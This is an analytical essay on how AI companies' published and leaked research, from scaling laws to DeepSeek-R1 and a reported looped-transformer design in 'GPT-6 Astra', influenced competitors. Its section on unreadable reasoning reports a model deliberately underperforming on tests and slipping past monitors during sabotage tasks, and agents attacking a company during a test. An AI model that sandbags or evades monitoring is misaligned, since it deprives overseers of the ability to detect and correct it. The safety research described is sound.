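R is the success rate after training with compute C, R_0 is the starting rate, and A is the highest rate the method can reach. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total improvement, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, with A at 60 percent, C_mid at 1,000 hours and B equal to 1. It would reach 40 percent after 1,000 hours, 50 percent after 3,000 and 56 percent after 9,000.

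Unlike OpenAI's 2020 curves, this one levels off as the success rate nears its ceiling, so a developer needs to know the ceiling before paying for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depended on the method. Some methods that did well in short runs had low ceilings and would have been poor choices for long ones.

They reached a high ceiling mostly by combining ideas that others had published. One came from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, which had found that small rounding errors in the model's last layer were disrupting the training. Storing that layer's numbers more precisely raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, had a higher ceiling than the DeepSeek, DAPO and MiniMax recipes. This is another example of Cottier's diffusion cascade, but here many of the ideas spread from Chinese companies to an American one.

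In the longest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. Such a forecast helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but it extends only to twice the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI had extended its 2020 curves more than a hundredfold. Khatri and colleagues also measured success on problems from the same collection they used for training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on other subjects in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that reliability varied with the subject and the mix of training problems.

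### Whether reasoning training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They tested this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

The trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each.

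A base model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training replaces the reasoning that occasionally solved this problem with reasoning that usually works on others, the model's average score goes up. But the trained model may never solve this problem, which would shrink the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems by hand and found that, for most of them, the base models had produced at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, which suggests they were not just guessing. The base models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. With distillation, by contrast, a small model could learn kinds of reasoning from its teacher that it had not produced before.

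Others have since found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from Alibaba and Google, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics they mostly confirmed the earlier result. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the Alibaba model could rarely solve, training raised that model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Adding some programming problems to the training set changed whether the range of problems the model could solve on another test grew or shrank. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

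Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average against 3.24, but 12.7 percent of its solutions used a strategy that the base model had not tried in 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have found it. Cheng and colleagues think that training mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy, and that this can explain both results. The model solves more problems if training makes a rare but useful strategy common, and fewer if training suppresses one.

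DeepSeek's own account partly supports the sceptics. The company concluded that base models already have great potential for reasoning, which training brings out if the problems are hard and a program can check the answers. Bringing out that potential is what matters to most users, because they can't check a thousand answers to find the right one. But if the sceptics are mostly right, the published recipe is much more useful to a company with a strong base model than to one without. A company with a weak model would do better to train it on a stronger model's outputs.

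### Allegations of distillation

American companies say that Chinese developers have done this with American models. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

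Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. On 8 September 2026, US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct, and at the end of the month OpenAI made a new accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

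DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's memo when Liu wrote, but it had already denied the central charge about R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers, in documents released with the *Nature* paper, said R1 had not learned by copying other models' answers. They said the base model's training text came only from web pages and e-books, but admitted that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

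In its defence, DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that the method works without any of o1's reasoning to copy, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek did when it trained R1.

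The Chinese government rejected the September accusations as groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. That is true, and developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic object to rivals distilling their models in violation of their terms of service and, Anthropic says, through fake accounts.

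Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a Chinese company has little to gain from admitting it relied on a rival. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. A company may have collected millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own research.

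Even so, DeepSeek's experiments with its smaller models show why the companies are worried. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary small models into good reasoners, and Anthropic alleges that the three companies collected 20 times as many exchanges. But those examples included R1's full chain of thought, and an imitator who sees only a summary, as o1's users did, has less to learn from.

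A developer that keeps its method secret but sells access to the model is therefore only partly protected. Its rivals may not learn how to train the next model, but they can still train their own models on the current one's outputs. The developer can hide the model's reasoning, close suspicious accounts and refuse customers in some countries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that such measures may stop direct collection, but a rival can also buy conversations from third parties, which is much harder to prevent.

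## GPT-6 Astra, 2026: a reported design choice draws attention to public research

On the night of 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a news site reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. A model with this design passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can compute more without writing more. OpenAI had announced o1 itself in 2024, though without explaining the method, whereas competitors learned about this design choice from the press. Recurrent depth was already largely public, because researchers elsewhere had been publishing versions of it since 2018.

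### The report and OpenAI's reply

The story came from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a subscriber-only article based on inside sources. The next day, Reece (2026) speculated in *Astra*, a post on his personal blog, that someone might have leaked the story on purpose to get controversial news out early. One reader of the article reported that it likened OpenAI's approach to Huginn, a small academic model from 2025.

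OpenAI's researchers objected to the article's tone more than to its main claim. As Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, they said the company had limited its use of the technique so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Saying that OpenAI limited the technique comes close to confirming that Astra uses it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on the dispute. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design in 2023, so outsiders can't turn this into a number of layers or repetitions.

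In these replies, OpenAI did not say which layers Astra repeats, how often, or how much the model gains from the repetition. Pachocki promised to give more details later. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

### How the loop works

An ordinary transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a fixed series of layers. A leading model probably has about 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer has its own parameters and changes the numbers a little. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer. Hard and easy tokens get the same number of layers. A reasoning model gets around this limit by writing a chain of thought, because each token it writes gives it another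 pass through the layers.

A looped model, the other common name for one with recurrent depth, makes each trip longer:

1. The first layers turn the text into an internal state, which is a list of numbers for each token.
2. A block of middle layers changes this state.
3. The model feeds the result back into the same block and repeats this several times.
4. The last layers use the final state to choose the next token.

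A Bloomberg column in Mint compares this design to a factory in which a few workstations handle the product repeatedly, instead of many workstations handling it once. Suppose a model has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. With 32 passes through the loop, it computes as many steps as a model with 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2) but stores the parameters of only eight layers.

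The loop saves memory but not computation. The usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token still applies, but the parameters inside the loop count once for every pass:

operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters outside the loop + passes × parameters inside it)

With one billion parameters outside the loop and two billion inside, a model uses about 6 billion operations per token for one pass and 18 billion for four. The four-pass version therefore saves compute only if it needs less than a third as many tokens to reach an answer, or if it does as well as a much larger model. Kahn writes that in some studies looped models have matched ordinary ones using 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but he does not name the studies.

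### Public research since 2018

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues published an early looped transformer, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. According to the online primer *Recursive Transformers*, it reused the same layers and could vary the number of passes. In 2024 another group found that looped transformers could imitate step-by-step learning algorithms with far fewer parameters than standard ones. A later method, Mixture-of-Recursions, added a small component that sets the number of passes according to what each token needs, so that easy tokens leave the loop early.

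These ideas had reached full language models by 2025:

| Model | Published | Parameters | Passes through the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | About 32 in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro (ByteDance) | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige 4.2-3B | 2026 | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie | July 2026 | 20 billion, about 2 billion used per token | 2 |

Huginn's developers found that extra passes helped more on problems that need more reasoning. The model's scores on simple science questions soon levelled off, while its scores on arithmetic word problems kept rising over more passes.

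The larger and newer models in the table use fewer passes. Nanbeige's developers ran all 22 of its layers twice and found this the best compromise. Raschka reports that further passes brought barely any improvement and made training much slower and more expensive. Researchers had generally found that, for the same compute, adding parameters worked better than adding passes. Loopie's developers claimed to have overcome this disadvantage, but with only two passes.

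In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee noted in June 2026 that existing methods of reasoning without written text did worse than written chains of thought in models with more than a billion parameters. They turned to looping to close the gap.

### What competitors could learn

By September 2026, a competitor could read how to build and train a looped model and download one to study. Published research did not show whether looping was worthwhile in models as large as those the leading companies build, and results from smaller models were mixed. The press report suggested that OpenAI thought looping was worthwhile at that scale. OpenAI can afford comparisons that academic groups cannot, so its choice is some evidence for the technique, even without published numbers.

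This was a much weaker existence proof than the o1 announcement, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's performance comes from recurrent depth. Raschka thought it was probably very little and called the loop "just a tiny architectural tweak". If he is right, a rival impressed by Astra could spend heavily on looping and gain almost nothing. OpenAI's rule for dividing compute similarly misled developers after 2020, but it came with data that others could check.

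OpenAI's closest rivals may have learned the least from the report. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article that relays TechCrunch's account of the original story, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique. This claim is third-hand, and the companies may have discussed the technique without using it, but it suggests that they already knew the idea. For them, the report was closer to what Bostrom called an attention hazard, since it gave them a new reason to take up an idea they could have read about years earlier. It might have settled an argument inside one of those companies, as GPT-3 seems to have helped do at DeepMind.

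OpenAI's attempts to reassure people also gave away information. Safety researchers wanted to know how far the company had taken the technique, and Pachocki could not answer without revealing something about the design. Competitors could conclude from his answer that OpenAI had not needed an extremely deep loop to build Astra. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its precautions will often face this problem, because the details that would reassure them can also help rivals.

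### Reasoning that people cannot read

The technique attracted so much attention mainly because it might affect safety. Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and investigators relied on them after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. But the reasoning a model does inside a loop exists only as thousands of numbers, not as text, and researchers are just beginning to learn to interpret them.

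OpenAI staff had warned about this. Pachocki and many others co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which recommends more research into monitoring models' written reasoning, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. In his 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak explained that monitoring works partly because a transformer has to write down its reasoning on difficult tasks. He listed a shift towards reasoning in internal states as one of four threats to monitoring. A loop reduces the need to write reasoning down, since the model can do more computation before each token.

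Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

OpenAI acknowledged on launch day that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. The overview does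 not mention recurrent depth.

According to Gizmodo, Korbak said the decline came from models becoming more intelligent and not from "architecture changes". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave three reasons for the longer trend. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which can teach the models to write what their supervisors want to see. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any reasoning.

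Raschka also doubted that the loop was to blame. Every transformer does some of its work in internal states, and a developer could get the same effect by making the model larger. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so they have less to write. He pointed out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Sol, needs 80 percent more tokens to do about as well, yet nobody calls Sol less transparent for that reason.

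These are good reasons not to blame the loop for everything, but they do not show that it had no effect. Pachocki's last reason is that models can do more without writing, which is also what extra passes are meant to achieve. OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a similar model trained without the loop to separate the two, and it has not published such a comparison.

If Pachocki's figure is right, the loop in Astra is probably not a drastic change. A model that runs 32 layers twice does not obviously hide more reasoning than one that runs 64 layers once. Critics worry more about later increases, because a developer can raise the number of passes much more easily than it can train a deeper model. Huginn could use 64 passes although it was rarely trained with so many. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could later increase the repetition so much that nobody could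 monitor the model's reasoning.

Researchers may be able to recover some of what they lose without a written chain of thought. In some looped models, they can convert the internal state into a token after every pass and see where the model's choice changes. In an informal test of Ouro, the choice stayed the same for more than 95 percent of tokens, so a monitor could focus on the rest. But researchers can't see why a choice changed, which they often could from a written chain of thought.

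### Whether competitors followed

In earlier cases, critics of publication mainly feared that rivals would make faster progress, but with Astra they feared that rivals would copy a design that makes models harder to oversee. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, wrote that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". The columnist in Mint accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting a more dangerous race, but did not name any company that had changed its plans.

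Competitors would have commercial reasons to follow. The design may bring savings, and, as Kahn notes, a model that writes down less of its reasoning is harder to distil.

It is not known whether the report has changed any competitor's plans. By early October only five weeks had passed, very little time to design, train and release a large model. Nanbeige's developers, for example, trained theirs from scratch on 28 trillion tokens. If a rival announces a looped model this autumn, work on it could easily have begun before September.

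Smaller experiments can start sooner, but their timing does not show what prompted them. In October Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* described a test by a small Lithuanian company. Its engineers took two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen family and repeated a few of their middle layers without any further training. They used this rule for each pass:

x ← x + (1/K) × (g(x) − x)

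Here x is the internal state, g(x) is what the repeated layers would turn it into, and K is the number of passes. With two passes, each moves the state halfway towards g(x), which keeps the later layers' inputs from differing too much from those in training. The engineers tried dozens of settings on each model, and none improved its score on a broad knowledge test by more than chance could explain.

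The company got the idea from a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, who reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion. Digisensus wanted to know whether any gain would remain in larger models. Its result provides little evidence about models trained to loop from the start, such as Nanbeige.

A later increase in research on looping would also be hard to attribute to Astra, because such research was already increasing before the story broke. Better evidence would come from people inside a rival company who could say when and why it decided to train a looped model.

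The report also helped people who wanted to restrain the technique, because they learned about the design two days before the launch and would not have learned about it from OpenAI's safety overview. After it was published, Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI safety, argued that laws might be needed to stop companies from competing to abandon readable reasoning.

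## How far publication moved competitors' money and research

A competitor can read a paper without changing its plans, so showing that a disclosure redirected money or research requires finding a decision that would have gone differently without it. Such evidence is scarce for the seven disclosures in the table below. An empty cell means that nobody has published an estimate.

| Case | Disclosed | Withheld | Time to first comparable result elsewhere | Best estimate of acceleration | Quality of evidence |
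|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Method and smallest model | Larger models for up to nine months; training code and full dataset | 6 months | | Good for students and academics, poor for large companies |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Return to compute and a rule for dividing it | Possibly GPT-3, already trained | Baidu and MIT published similar laws earlier | | Poor |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Results, design and training settings | Weights, training code and full dataset | 7 months (Gopher, announced after 19) | 6 months (1 to 18) | Fair: trends and a few interviews |
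| Chinchilla, 2022 | Corrected rule and training settings | Weights | 11 months (LLaMA) | | Good on the change of direction, poor on timing |
| o1, 2024 | Test scores and two charts | Training method and raw chain of thought | 69 days for o1-preview, 130 for o1 | | Poor |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Method and weights | Training code and data | Same day (Kimi k1.5); 2 months to an open version on a smaller model | | Good for outside researchers, poor for leading companies |
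| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Use of recurrent depth, through the press | Details of the design and how much it helps | Smaller looped models came earlier; none of similar size is known | | Very poor |

The lags do not match how much was disclosed, and probably depend more on the cost of the work and how far along the followers already were. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the day DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot have used the R1 paper. Evidence about whether publication redirected money has to come from sources other than the lags, such as companies' internal documents, their spending and what they do with their own research.

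### Microsoft's six months with BERT

One such document is an email exchange among Microsoft's leaders that became public in 2024 through the US Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google (Business Insider, 2024). Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June 2019.

In the email *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott admitted he had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to build game-playing programs. He took them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

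Microsoft had tried to copy BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the largest GPT-2. It had what Scott called "the template" for the model, but training still took about six months because Microsoft's infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had BERT at least six months before that, which gave it a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones before Microsoft had its copy. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

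Microsoft faced this delay even with Google's template to follow, but it could use the template to see how far behind it was. Its engineers could not blame the idea for the delay, because they were following a design that worked.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced an exclusive partnership on 22 July, 40 days after the email, according to Windows Report's *Email reveals Microsoft was mighty worried about Google gaining ground in AI*. Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to Tech News's Newsletter. In Fortune, Confino (2024) credited the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. But Nadella replied to Scott the same day, saying the email explained why he wanted "us to do this", so he already favoured the deal. Forty days is also a short time to negotiate such a deal, and Windows Report acknowledges that talks may have begun earlier.

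Scott was worried about Google's products as well as the papers. Microsoft tracked how well those products worked, and models like BERT had just raised Google Search's score on one measure of question answering by ten percentage points. He also found Gmail's sentence completion "scarily good". He would probably still have been worried if Google had kept BERT's design secret and used it in the same products.

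The email therefore supports only the claim that Google's published research helped Microsoft's leaders make or justify a large investment, and that Google's products helped at least as much. The court exhibit has long redactions, and the unredacted text does not mention GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced four months before the email.

Microsoft caught up quickly once it made the effort. By early 2020 it had trained a 17-billion-parameter model, 50 times the size of BERT-large. That speed suggests it had lacked commitment and infrastructure more than knowledge.

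### Training compute before and after 2020

If OpenAI's 2020 papers drew a lot of extra money into large models, training compute should have grown faster afterwards. In 2024 Epoch AI looked for changes in the growth rate, using its records up to May of that year. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020 but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, though the date of the slowdown is uncertain.

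The largest language models grew faster than the rest of the field until about the middle of 2020, then slowed to about fivefold a year. The estimated date of the slowdown is close to GPT-3's launch, but Epoch's 90 percent interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Epoch thinks language models started small and grew quickly until they were as large as any other AI models, after which they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

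Growth therefore slowed at about the time the papers might have sped it up. Individual companies show no clear jump either. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's top models grew about fivefold a year and Meta's about sevenfold. Epoch found no decisive evidence that Google had sped up, even with Gemini Ultra in 2023.

GPT-4's training compute also fits the earlier trend. Epoch's data from before June 2020 suggest that the training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of three to seven each year. Starting from GPT-3, that rate would put the largest model of March 2023 between about 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. GPT-3 may itself have been ahead of the trend, which this comparison cannot test because it starts from GPT-3.

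These figures are good evidence against a sudden boom in 2020, but they could easily fail to show a smaller effect. If compute was growing fivefold a year, moving that growth forward by six months would raise a model's compute by a factor of only 2.2, which would be hard to see among models that varied so much.

The papers may also have kept growth in training compute from slowing further. Epoch suggests that beyond about 10^22 FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which were harder to build than the small ones they had used. A company facing that expense needed a stronger reason to continue, and the scaling laws provided one. The trend can't show what companies would have done without the papers.

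Total compute also doesn't show what companies used it for. Two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Epoch treats as outliers, were among the largest training runs before 2018. By mid-2020 language models had caught up with the largest models in training compute, so developers had moved computing power towards language. But most of this shift came before GPT-3, and OpenAI's 2020 papers cannot have started it.

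### Papers and products

In March 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better than the original. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's own, and OpenAI trained it to produce answers that people would rank highly. The company used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November. Google's researchers could have read about the method almost nine months before ChatGPT appeared.

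Google's emergency response came after ChatGPT was released as a product. On 22 December, SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google regarded tools like ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had disrupted the work of numerous groups and that Google was moving teams to new AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023.

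Google already had the technology. Fortune (2023) noted that Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that had been in the news the year before. Google employees had worked on a chatbot by 2020, but executives feared that public demonstrations could damage the company's reputation and search advertising, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Five days after ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2022) still wrote that Google's parent company had little to gain from rushing out early projects, but within three weeks of the release, Google's managers had changed their priorities.

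Competitors had learned from ChatGPT's popularity that many people wanted to talk to such a model despite its mistakes. The InstructGPT paper could not have shown this, because it described a method and tested it with paid reviewers. Three years later the positions were reversed. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red as Google's Gemini advanced (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

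In these cases executives changed course because of a rival's product, much as Scott had worried about Search and Gmail. Something similar happened with GPT-3 in 2020, when the public ignored the paper but noticed the demonstrations. Published research can still shorten the work of developing methods once a company has decided to compete.

### Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek-R1

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Many investors feared that if a Chinese company could train such a model cheaply, developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

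The fall in share price shows that investors were paying attention to R1. It is poor evidence that anyone redirected research, because a lower share price doesn't cut a laboratory's budget or move researchers to new projects. The fall also followed publicity rather than the paper's release, since DeepSeek's paper had already been available for a week.

Developers did not act on the investors' fears, either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in the 2023 surge but still rapid. A cheaper training method can also make a company want more chips, because each one achieves more.

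### What companies do with their own findings

Companies know better than outsiders what competitors could learn from their papers, so when a company gives up the benefits of publishing, it presumably expects to protect something valuable.

Google changed its publication policy in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His staff had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that from then on, Google would release papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

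DeepMind tightened its rules too. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An embargo makes commercial sense only if DeepMind thinks rivals would learn something from the paper that they could not soon work out themselves.

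Managers who blame publication for a competitor's success may be wrong. OpenAI built on the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017, but Google had a chatbot of its own that it chose not to release. After ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders may have found it easier to blame the published research than their decision to hold back the chatbot.

The transformer paper has nevertheless become a warning to other companies. AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla pointed out that Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid it for them (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). Researcher Nur Ahmed compared AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent.

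In a study of 317 AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion while privately owned, more than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies use to announce their work, so it understates how much they disclose.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a different reason for withholding research. The company generally did not publish work on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a similar reason the same month. He told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, because he expected AI to become too powerful for openness to be wise.

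As with the delayed GPT-3 paper, either commercial secrecy or caution could lead a company to hold back research, but what else it withholds sometimes helps show which motive is behind the decision. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models. A wish to slow down AI would hardly explain that, since such results do little to help rivals build better systems.

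Anthropic's handling of its first Claude model is better evidence of caution. The company trained the model in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot. But Anthropic published this account after ChatGPT had shown how valuable such a product could be, and by then the company had begun offering Claude to customers.

The same difficulty has since arisen over outside evaluators' findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar statement. On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October.

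The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it let evaluators it had previously worked with decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

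Reuters' sources said the companies were afraid that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. They evidently thought a visitor could learn something valuable just by being there. But details that reveal a trade secret may also show how dangerous a model is, and a reader cannot tell whether a redaction protects a method or hides an embarrassing result.

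### Other reasons to spend more

Cheaper computing, one alternative explanation for the growth of large models, doesn't account for most of the growth at the frontier. It did help groups that came late, such as Meta with its copy of GPT-3. Epoch AI attributes most of the increase in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and a smaller part to better hardware. According to its *Data on AI Models*, the main cause at the frontier since 2018 has probably been more chips in each cluster. The price of computing alone doesn't explain why companies decided to pay for those chips.

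Some knowledge moved between companies when employees changed jobs. Anthropic is the clearest example. Several of its founders had developed the scaling laws at OpenAI and led the work on GPT-3, so they would have known the results even if OpenAI had published nothing. Staff moves are less likely to explain the models that Huawei and Naver announced within a year of the GPT-3 paper.

Companies value what researchers know beyond their papers. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper, which anyone can read for free, yet Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai. It also reports that he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic.

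Independent discovery explains some of the quick responses, particularly to o1 and the report about Astra, because other groups were already working on related methods. It explains large investments less well, because a finding can be available for years before anyone who controls a budget acts on it, as happened with Baidu's scaling results.

Product revenue is the most convincing alternative explanation for the years after ChatGPT. Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion by April 2026, according to an Axios report relayed by Anews. A company whose sales are growing this fast does not need someone else's paper to justify a larger training run. The Anews article also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the most advanced models were now the least transparent. Yet Epoch AI still estimates that the training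 compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the growth did not depend on companies continuing to publish their methods.

DeepMind, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft paid for very large language models between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. These models earned them little directly, so revenue is a poor explanation for the spending. Other companies' research results are most likely to have influenced spending in those years, because managers had few sales to guide them.

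### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper changed how developers divided their computing budgets. Google and DeepSeek both tested its rule for themselves. The paper was not the only cause of the change, though, since small models are also cheaper to run.

GPT-3 probably led DeepMind, and perhaps Google, to commit more resources to language models sooner. That claim depends on a few people's recollections, and the commitments probably came only months earlier than they otherwise would have. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is better documented, but most of the evidence points to Google's work as the reason for it.

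DeepSeek's paper clearly redirected outside researchers, and some people at Meta, towards its training method. Nobody has shown that the paper changed a leading company's total budget. o1 plausibly led competitors to move people and computing power towards reasoning, but those companies have not described their earlier plans. No evidence yet connects the report about Astra with any rival's spending.

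Training compute did not start growing faster after OpenAI's 2020 papers, and Google treated OpenAI as an emergency only when OpenAI had a popular product. The much larger claim that the papers set off the AI investment boom does not fit this evidence.

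## Why a disclosed result cannot be withdrawn, and what can still be held back

A company that regrets publishing a scaling result can delete the paper from its website, but its competitors will keep their copies and continue using what they learned. If the company has withheld the result, it can still publish it later. This asymmetry is the main argument for waiting before publishing, though the argument is stronger for some kinds of findings than for others.

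### Why publication is hard to undo

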